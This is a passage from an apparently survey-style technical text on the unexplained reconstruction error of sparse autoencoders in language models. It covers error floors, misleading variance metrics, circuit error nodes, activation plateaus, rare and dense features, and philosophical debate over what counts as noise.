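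Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar floor in Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the fit as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

This comes to 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for about a million. Getting within one percentage point of the floor would take about 47 million latents.

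Both floors are extrapolated beyond any trained dictionary and apply to one kind of SAE, which has a fixed number of active latents. The unexplained variance also depends on the text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single subject area explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than the general-purpose SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

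### How a few huge activations flatter the score

The percentage of variance explained also depends on what the error is divided by. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation instead of by its variance. Suppose an activation has a single entry, which is 9 half the time and 11 the other half. An SAE that always returned 10 would explain none of the variance (an FVU of 1), but the *Llama Scope* formula would give about 99 percent explained.

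FVU has a related weakness in models with the few enormous values called massive activations, which occur on only a small share of tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that these values put 99.888 percent of the variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions).

In Qwen, the dominant direction accounts for 99.888 percent of the variance, and everything else accounts for 0.112 percent. The SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly but misses 33 percent of the remaining variance, or about 0.037 percent of the total. It therefore explains 99.96 percent of the total variance, but an SAE that reconstructed only the dominant direction would still explain 99.89 percent.

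Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of several models. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the activation:

| Model | Variance along main direction | Total FVU | FVU in other directions | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
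| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAE explains less of the variance in the other directions than the Gemma 2 9B SAE does, and it harms its model's predictions more, even though its total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 180 times lower.

Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE for Qwen had used about 63 of its 64 latents to help rebuild that direction. Freeing those latents reduced FVU in the other directions from 33 to 22 percent and made the increase in loss 44 percent smaller. In the other eight models they measured, FVU in the other directions fell by less than a twentieth of its value. This suggests that massive activations obscure most of the remainder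 but do not cause it.

They probably don't distort the floors found in GPT-4 and Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues rescaled every GPT-4 activation to the same length before training. In Gemma Scope, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction is typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total FVU.

### The cost in predictions

Replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one and measuring the rise in prediction loss tests what the model loses more directly than FVU does. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.1 means this probability typically falls by about 10 percent.

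*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With about 20 latents active, the loss rose by 0.58 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and by 0.38 for one of 65,536. With about 640 active, it rose by only about 0.01. But each activation has just 2,304 entries, so a description that uses 640 latents is hardly sparse. Dropping the sparsity requirement can make the unexplained remainder almost arbitrarily small.

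Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called *loss recovered*, which compares it with the rise from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing does so much damage that even a large rise in loss can score high. For the SAE with 4,096 latents, zeroing would raise the loss by more than 7, so a rise of 0.58 counts as 92 percent recovered, even though it cuts the typical probability of the right token by 44 percent. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two kinds of score are not comparable.

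Gao and colleagues proposed training compute as a more meaningful unit. A language model's loss falls predictably with more training compute, so researchers can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose loss matches that of the model with the SAE inserted. GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered.

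The compute figure sounds drastic partly because loss falls slowly with compute. If ten times more compute lowered the loss by 11 percent, an SAE that raised the loss by 12 percent would bring it back to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Even so, a gap of this size matters to anyone who wants to explain what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't.

Researchers often call the remainder "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues show that published figures under this name measure different things. The figures from Templeton and colleagues and from Engels and colleagues are shares of variance. In Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, sparse dictionaries replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, and about 39 percent of the influence traced from input to output, weighted by its strength, passed through error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers felt that their tracing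 method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These figures cannot be converted into one another.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. He then used KL divergence to measure how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random points. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it did not come from errors building up across the text. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall systematically on directions that matter to the model.

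Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the random points were a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random step is equally likely to point in any direction. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. If later layers responded to only 100 of these, an average of 13 percent of a random step's squared length would lie in those 100 dimensions, and the rest would have no effect.

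For a fairer comparison, Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation along the difference between two other activations. In the linear picture this difference is itself a sum of feature directions,

x₁ − x₂ = (f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂))v₁ + (f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂))v₂ + … ,

so the step goes in directions that the model plausibly uses. Steps of this kind changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length. At layer 6 the match was close, but at some other layers a gap remained, which they could not explain.

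The reply convincingly answers the charge that SAE errors are pathological, but the errors still do about as much damage as equally large steps in a realistic direction. Engels and colleagues found something similar in larger models, where the part of the error that a linear function of the activation could predict and the part it couldn't each raised the loss in proportion to its size.

That proportion holds for ordinary SAEs but not in general. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different information. Suppose two texts have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2). One SAE reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 2), and another as (2, 0) and (0, 1). Both SAEs use one latent per text and have the same total squared error. If later layers use only the first coordinate, only the first SAE's error harms the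 model.

*End-to-end* SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, and they often have large reconstruction errors but small effects on predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose errors lie almost at right angles to the direction in which the prediction loss changes fastest. Replacing the model's activations with this SAE's reconstructions can lower the loss below the original model's.

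A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that split concept vectors into two parts, one of which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When the researchers swapped that part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. When they swapped the rest of the vector instead, it appeared in only 5 percent. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have replicated this, and the experiment did not test SAE errors. Still, it is a good reason not to infer that a dictionary with an FVU of 20 percent captures 80 percent of what the model does.

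### Error terms in circuits

The remainder causes a more practical problem when researchers try to explain how a model performs a particular task. Marks and colleagues developed a way to build circuits out of SAE latents. Since the latents don't add up to the full activation, the circuit also includes the reconstruction error at each layer as an *error node*. An error node can influence the model's answer, but it has no interpretation.

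One of their tasks tests whether Gemma 2 2B chooses the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". They measure how well a circuit accounts for the model's performance by its *faithfulness*,

(circuit's score − baseline score) ÷ (full model's score − baseline score).

The score measures how strongly the model favors the right form, and the baseline replaces every component with its average over many prompts. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged the circuit, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did much less damage.

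In a follow-up, other researchers looked more closely at the residual error nodes. They first found that average faithfulness was misleading, because the formula gives extreme values when the model assigns the two forms nearly equal probability. When they kept only prompts where one form was clearly more likely, the faithfulness of an example circuit of about 1,000 components fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

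They then kept all the latents and replaced only the error nodes at the last word with their average values, in every layer but the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to roughly 0.8. Much of the errors' influence on the answer therefore seems to pass through latents that the SAEs find. A circuit without error nodes would include those latents but leave out some of the inputs the model needs to compute them.

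The damage from removing errors builds up across layers. Removing them from a few neighboring layers in the first half of the model did only mild harm, though apparently more than removing latents of similar importance. Removing the errors from layers 11 to 18 together lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

These results are preliminary and come from one grammatical task in one model. Replacing many error nodes at once also produces activations that would never normally occur in the model, which could itself cause some of the damage. A useful control would leave the errors in place and add equally large differences between real activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did at single layers of GPT-2.

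## What can "noise" mean in a deterministic network?

A trained language model's weights and input text determine every activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. A brain cell, by contrast, responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. A chatbot's replies vary because a program picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, but this happens after the network has computed them. So researchers who call the unexplained part of the activations "noise" must mean something other than chance. The word has at least six possible meanings here, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

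The familiar meaning of noise is measurement error. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) uses the melting point of lead as an example. Repeated thermometer readings differ slightly because of many small causes, such as exactly when the observer notices the melting. If these causes are independent, about equally strong, additive, and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the readings form a bell curve, and their mean is a good estimate of the true melting point. Bogen and Woodward call the readings *data* and the melting point a *phenomenon*. They argue that a theory of molecules should explain the phenomenon, and that no single theory could explain each reading.

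The scatter in the readings has causes too, but nobody can record them all, as one can in a network. Repeating a run of the network gives the same result, so researchers average over different texts instead, such as many sentences that contain "Monday". This treats the rest of each sentence as a collection of small, independent causes, which it may not be. In Jerpelea's experiment, for example, traces of the previous hidden state did not cancel out in the averages.

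### Six meanings and their tests

| What "noise" means | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable from the variables considered | Try to predict the component from those variables on new text |
| Without effect on the output | Replace the component with its average or its value from another text, and see whether the output changes |
| Interference between features | Calculate how far the other active features should disturb a reading, and compare |
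| Left over from random initialization | Compare the network with its untrained version and with copies trained from other starting weights |
| Error introduced by the dictionary | Keep the network fixed, change the dictionary or its encoder, and see whether the component disappears |
| Not compressible | Look for a description shorter than the full list of numbers |

Some of these tests can't prove that a component is noise. If a prediction fails, a better predictor might succeed, and a component that has no effect on one text might matter on another. The hardest possibility to rule out is that the component has a short description nobody has found. A network's "random" starting weights, for example, usually come from a short program and a seed, but anyone without the program would find no pattern in them.

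A component can be noise in one sense and not in another. In the weekday experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the time of day shifted activations predictably around the ring, but moving them around the ring barely changed the predicted hour. An axis outside the ring also tracks clock time. A researcher who knew only the weekday couldn't predict an activation's position along that axis and might dismiss the differences as random variation, but changes of this kind do affect the model's predictions.

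Incompressible information can still matter. The digits of a memorized phone number may have no shorter description, but the model needs all of them to answer correctly. The lasting effects of random initialization can matter too. The direction a network uses for French may depend on its starting weights, but later layers rely on that direction once training has settled on it.

Dictionary error can consist entirely of signal, as in the earlier example with three directions in a plane, where the encoder missed one feature and assigned the wrong strength to the other.

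### How large is interference?

In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a dot product that is zero on average and typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. Suppose fifty features are active at strength 1, and a later layer takes the dot product with the direction of a feature that is absent. The reading should be zero, but each active feature adds or subtracts about 1/64. If all fifty pushed the same way, the reading would be 50/64, or 0.78, almost as high as for a feature that is really present. With random signs the pushes partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

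√50 ÷ 64 = 0.11.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for random dictionaries. With k active features in d dimensions, an absent feature's reading typically differs from zero by √(k/d). Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises this difference to 0.16, and quadrupling the number of dimensions halves it.

A disturbance of 0.11 is small compared with a feature at strength 1, but it can still cause errors when a network has many features. If a reading above 0.5 counts as "present", a disturbance must be about 4.5 times the typical size to make an absent feature look present. If disturbances follow a bell curve, this happens about three times in a million, so a network with a million features would wrongly detect about three absent features at each token. Features weaker than about 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from interference.

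Interference is repeatable, even though its bell curve resembles that of measurement error. The same fifty features at the same strengths produce the same disturbance every time, and anyone who knew their directions could calculate and subtract it. The resulting mistakes also come in clusters. Li and colleagues study a layer that has to report, for every pair of features, whether both are present. One badly disturbed reading can spoil every pair that includes that feature. When very few of the features are active and the threshold is fixed halfway, bringing the average number of mistakes close to zero takes about twice as many dimensions as making it very likely that there are none, because rare inputs with many mistakes raise the average.

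Interference does not cause reconstruction error by itself. The activation is an exact sum of its features, so a dictionary with the right directions and strengths would reconstruct it perfectly. Interference can add to the unexplained remainder only by causing errors in the encoder's estimates of the strengths. Real features are not arranged at random, so 0.11 is only a rough guide to the size of the interference.

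### Activation plateaus

If each layer computed new features from slightly wrong readings, the errors could grow from layer to layer. A network that computes with superposed features therefore needs *error correction*, some way to remove small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for signs of this in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* by rotating early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, when the activation had moved by about two thirds of its own length. Heimersheim and Mendel call such a region of little change an *activation plateau*.

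Part of this robustness comes from the number of dimensions. A random turn of 40 degrees spreads over all 768 dimensions, so it typically changes the activation along any one direction by only about 2 percent of the activation's length. The same is true when the starting point is random, yet Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateau around artificial activations drawn from a bell curve. The model therefore responds differently to activations from real text.

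In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved one real activation toward another in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". As they moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to the other's in equal steps, the output stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly, then stayed nearly constant again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the change was generally more abrupt in larger models and later in training. In untrained models the output changed almost evenly, so these plateaus in the output develop during training.

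In GPT-2 Large, the MLPs create the plateaus. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) fixed the output of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at its average over all the steps between two prompts. Fixing attention made little difference, but fixing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement. A small disturbance can therefore have a clear effect on the next layer and almost none on the output, so whether it appears to have an effect depends on where one measures.

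Plateaus are evidence for noise in the table's second sense, because small displacements from a real activation have little effect on the output. They don't show that variation with little effect is unpredictable or incompressible, or that it comes from interference. One reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that plateaus need not involve superposition, because a model that predicts well shouldn't change its output whenever its input changes slightly.

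Plateaus also don't show that the unexplained remainder of an SAE is harmless. Replacing activations with their reconstructions changes a model's predictions, so these errors are too large, or point in the wrong directions, to stay within a plateau. Small errors can also add up. Suppose the output changes only when an activation has moved by at least 0.5, and two components of length 0.3 point the same way. Removing either one has no effect, so testing them one at a time would classify both as noise, but removing both moves the activation by 0.6 and changes the output.

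### Does the model correct interference?

Error correction for superposition would have to suppress interference, which is spread in small amounts over many features, without suppressing the features themselves. Heimersheim and Mendel reported early evidence that steps toward another real activation leave the plateau sooner than random steps. Heimersheim became less confident in that result after Lee and Heimersheim found that the comparison was flawed because the steps involved subtracting the original activation.

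Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a more careful test on six models. They built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, then pushed layer 2 activations along single directions and mixtures of two. They summarized the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as its parts do, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each part, and higher if the mixture needs a larger push. In Gemma 2 9B, the median was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for SAE latents and 2.02 for random directions. The average for concept directions was above 2 in all six models.

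The difference is consistent but small. A push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along one of them, or about 5 percent larger at p = 2.30. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true features to show a larger difference, because their concept directions are only approximate. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which means a push 12 to 15 percent larger.

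They also describe an explanation that doesn't need fixed feature directions. Normal activations may lie on a curved surface, and the model may move slightly displaced activations back onto it. What the model removes could still be called noise, but it would be distance from the surface instead of interference between directions. The experiment can't rule this out. Their preliminary attempts to find features by searching for a high p were also disappointing, because they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

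### Small variance can still matter

Researchers often keep the few axes along which activations vary most and treat the rest as noise. In the Anthropic note on linear representations, Olah warns against this for curved features. Even if a curve looks clean in its first few axes, the remaining axes may be "essential to achieving the correct geometry", because they help keep nearby values apart.

For example, suppose a model represents the numbers 0 to 99 along a line, one unit apart, and also on a circle of radius 2 that repeats every ten numbers. The line accounts for 99.5 percent of the variance, but dropping the circle would reduce the distance between neighboring numbers from 1.59 units to 1 and remove the simplest way to read the last digit. GPT-J's number activations are similar in that a straight line fits them closely but is not precise enough for addition.

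The circle would not be noise in any of the table's six senses, which do not include low variance. It is predictable from the number, easy to describe, and useful to any later layer that needs the last digit.

### Is the division between pattern and noise a choice?

The line and the circle also illustrate a problem for Bogen and Woodward. They regard phenomena as part of the world, which investigators discover in their data. McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, replied that data don't determine which part of them is noise. Any series of numbers F(x) equals a simple pattern plus whatever is left over:

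F(x) = (a sin ωx + b cos ωx) + R(x).

This is true for every choice of a, b and ω, because R(x) makes up the difference. Measurements of the orbit of Mars can be described as a circle plus a large remainder, an ellipse plus a smaller one, or a more complicated curve plus an even smaller one. Kepler would have chosen the ellipse as the pattern to explain. Newton also explained the departures from it, which come from the gravity of other bodies. McAllister concludes that investigators decide which patterns count as phenomena. Apel (2011) rejects McAllister's starting point, that phenomena are patterns in data sets.

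A sparse dictionary divides an activation in this way, and a different dictionary divides the same activation differently. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) rejects two criteria that the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed for identifying real patterns, namely that they compress the data and that they recur in new data. How well a pattern compresses a data set depends on what else affected the data, so the same real cause can give the best compression in one experiment and not in another. Every pattern recurs in new data if one allows a large enough remainder, so the second criterion needs an arbitrary cutoff.

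McAllister also argues that every pattern in data is evidence of some real cause, including those that investigators set aside as noise. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to disregard the spectral lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere adds. Elizabeth Griffin later used the same records to find out how ozone levels had varied during the twentieth century.

Every pattern in a neural network's activations has a cause, because the weights and the text produce every part of an activation. This is trivially true and doesn't help to identify the units the network computes with. McAllister's argument against separating real patterns from the rest assumes that patterns in data are the only evidence of what produced them, but researchers can also intervene on a network. They can test whether changing a component changes a particular output, and the result is a fact about the network,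 however they first divided the activation.

Researchers still have to choose which output to measure, which texts to use and how large a change must be to count. Someone studying how Llama makes verbs agree with their subjects could reasonably treat the clock-time axis as noise if changes along it didn't affect the verbs, but it would be part of the signal for someone studying how the model answers questions about train times.

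## Is the unexplained remainder noise or unfound structure?

A simple formula applied to the activation can predict about half of the remainder, so much of it has structure, but that structure need not belong to the network. Part of the remainder probably consists of rare features that no SAE has found yet, and part comes from mistakes the SAEs make. Signals present on almost every token and features that lie on curves may also contribute. These causes can act together, and each would need a different fix.

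### Features too rare to find

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah argued that most of a model's features may be too rare for an SAE to find. One SAE found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco's neighborhoods. Claude also knows small coffee shops in the city and can say which streets cross. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. Olah called the missing features a kind of "dark matter" and thought that passages the model has memorized might add many more.

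The argument depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop by combining features for coffee, the neighborhood and the words in the shop's name, and then nothing would be missing from the dictionary.

Rare features are also hard to learn. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times in the training data of an SAE trained on 8 billion activations. Olah therefore thought it might be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency without much more efficient methods.

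If rare features explained all of the error, it should keep falling as dictionaries grow. In the curve fitted to Gemma 2 9B, using a hundred times as many latents would remove about 77 percent of the error that shrinks with dictionary size, but none of the floor, which is the error that remains at any size. Unless the floor is an artifact of extrapolation, something other than rare features must cause it.

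### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for features missing from SAEs by trying to predict the SAE error, x − x̂, from the activation x. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they used linear regression to fit a matrix B so that Bx was as close as possible to the error, then scored the fit on new activations.

A small example shows why the error from missing features should be predictable in this way. Suppose an activation is (2, 1, 3), with one feature along each axis, and the SAE has latents for only the first two. It returns (2, 1, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 3). A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly for every activation. Now suppose the SAE also makes a mistake about a feature it does have, ignoring the second feature whenever its strength is below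 1.5. The error in that coordinate is then 1 at strength 1 and 0 at strength 2, a pattern no matrix can reproduce.

The regression splits the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The prediction's R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE, which Engels and colleagues summarize as predicting about half of the error. Shi and colleagues point out that this score is an average over coordinates, which is not quite the same as the share of the total error predicted.

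Larger dictionaries had errors that were smaller but less predictable. In the middle layers these two changes roughly canceled, so with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed a nearly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, and only the linear error shrank. In some other layers the nonlinear error also fell slightly.

The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A single dot product with the activation predicted the error's squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. The errors of small SAEs also predicted those of large ones, so larger SAEs do poorly on mostly the same tokens.

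### What is in the nonlinear part?

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that the error has three sources:

error = features without a latent + dense signal + mistakes about features that have a latent.

The dense signal is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions. They argue that the missing features and the dense signal end up mostly in the linear error, and that the SAE's own mistakes end up mostly in the nonlinear error.

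This allows a rough breakdown of the unexplained variance for one Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,384 latents, about 60 of them active. The fitted curve gives an FVU of 31 percent, and the SAE's error splits about evenly into linear and nonlinear parts. Roughly 12 of the 31 points would then be features that larger dictionaries would find, 3 would be dense signal, and 15 or 16 would be the SAE's mistakes.

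Several tests support the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. One test tries to predict the error's squared length. Suppose two features at right angles always have strengths 2 and 3 when they are present. The dot product with (2, 3) then gives the squared length exactly, 4 for the activation (2, 0) and 13 for (2, 3). If a vector is a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal features, a dot product should therefore predict its squared length well. Across 329 SAEs, these predictions were almost perfect for whole activations, but notably less accurate for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

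Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. The difference is small, and both parts are hard, though not impossible, for an SAE to learn.

Evidence from specialized SAEs fits the same account. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that less of that error was linearly predictable. We would expect this if the linear error of the general-purpose SAEs included medical features they had no latents for.

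Both parts raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is noise in the sense of having no effect. But this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a mistake made by the SAE would also put a wrong vector into the model and harm its predictions.

The main weakness of the account is that a linear map may be unable to pick out very rare features. In the earlier example of 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, interference adds a variance of about 50/4,096, or 0.012, to the reading of any feature. If a missing feature has variance v, the best linear map recovers a share of about

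v ÷ (v + 0.012).

A feature present at strength 1 on a tenth of tokens has a variance of 0.09, so the map recovers 88 percent of it. If the feature is present on only one token in a thousand, the map recovers 8 percent, and if it is present on one in a million, less than 0.01 percent. Features for Olah's coffee shops would therefore end up in the nonlinear error, where Engels and colleagues expect few missing features.

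Their checks leave this possibility open. They used an SAE's output as an artificial activation with known features, then hid some of the latents and added noise. Their method estimated the two kinds of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. When they built activations from 100,000 random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The first check is more realistic because real features are not arranged at random, but its features were latents an SAE had already found, which are probably much more common than coffee shops.

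A weak encoder is a less likely cause of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's single pass with a step-by-step search for the best latents, which lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The search used the same dictionary, though, so the nonlinear error could still come from latents that point in slightly wrong directions. The outputs of SAEs for earlier parts of the model also predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error, so some of it is related to earlier computation.

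### Signals that are almost always present

A sparse dictionary is poorly suited to representing information the model uses on nearly every token. If an SAE can use only 60 latents at a time, a signal that is always present takes up one of the 60 on every token, and the SAE may reconstruct the activations better by using a different latent instead.

Language models do seem to have such signals. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines dense latents, those active on more than a tenth of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were artifacts of training. The paper removes the subspace of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25, then trains a new SAE on what is left. The new SAE learns almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of equally many ordinary latents doesn't have this effect. The density therefore comes from the activations, though this doesn't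 show that the model uses each dense direction.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's latents can't have negative strengths, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Others separate words such as nouns and verbs from words such as "the" and "in". In the last layers, some raise the scores of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. The researchers explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are only blurred mixtures of sparse features.

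These latents are already in the dictionary, so what they capture is not part of the remainder, but they make it plausible that the dictionary misses weaker dense signals. If those signals lie along a few directions, a separate always-on channel could carry them, as Engels and colleagues suggest. Delisle and Tan in effect built such a channel for the largest direction, but it made a large difference only in Qwen-2.5-7B, so most of the remainder must have another source.

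A dense signal spread over very many directions would be harder to deal with. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain an unstructured part of this kind, and compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with SAEs trained on random numbers from a bell curve. According to Shi and colleagues, error fell with dictionary size n roughly as n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 and n^(−0.04) for the random numbers. At those rates, a hundred times as many latents would remove about 70 percent of the error for GPT-2 but only 17 percent for the random numbers. An unstructured part would therefore look much like a floor on the error, although this doesn't show that it causes the floor in real models.

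### Latents spent on curves

Curved features could keep an SAE from finding rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If feature i is present with probability pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … .

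A one-dimensional feature needs only one latent. On a curve, each additional latent makes the tiling slightly finer, so the loss might fall gradually, as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents on the curve. Suppose β is 0.5 and the curve is present on a tenth of tokens. Adding one latent to the 1,000 already on the curve then lowers the total loss by about 1.6 millionths. A latent for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens can lower it by at most 1 millionth, so the SAE reduces its loss more by adding the latent to the curve.

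The severity of this problem depends on how quickly features become rare. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature be proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). In a simulation where α was 0.5 and a single common curve had a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

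Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of public SAEs are active, but they seem to have left out the 1 in their exponent. With the 1 included, the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative.

Their experiments on artificial shapes are more informative. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, SAEs were still improving slowly at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. This distance varies on real circles too, because a feature can be strong or weak. Runaway tiling should also produce many almost parallel latents. In public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at most about a hundred latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE that Michaud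 and colleagues inspected, those neighbors were never active.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B used more latents to represent curves than the number of dimensions requires, but probably not millions. Shi and colleagues note that curves alone can't explain an error floor, since finer tiling would keep reducing the error.

### Large errors where the linear picture is true

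An SAE can leave a large remainder even when activations are exactly sparse sums of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

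When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the directions they recovered belonged to the most common features. In this setup, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all appearances, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding most of the features. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

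The TopK result also shows that missing features are not the only source of error. If the 43 percent of features that the SAE recovered were the most common ones, they account for almost 99 percent of all feature appearances. The SAE still left 29 percent of the variance unexplained, so most of that error must come from wrong strengths and imprecise directions.

The test is harsher than a real model in one respect, because it has barely enough dimensions to recover the active features. A classical result on sparse recovery says that searching for the best sparse combination takes roughly k log(m/k) dimensions to find k active features out of m. That is about 100 dimensions for 20 features out of 3,200, and the test had only 100. For 60 features out of a million, it is about 580, and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. The 29 percent is therefore not an estimate of how much error SAEs introduce in language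 models.

Real features may cause other difficulties because, unlike these artificial ones, they often occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when the number of active latents is set wrongly, even if every true feature is linear. If too few latents are active, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether high scores on real activations show that an SAE has learned the right directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs whose latents had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. These SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for ordinary SAEs. An SAE whose directions were frozen at their random starting values still explained 58 percent. The SAEs with the 0.8 limit also did about as well as ordinary ones at changing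 one fact about a city without changing others.

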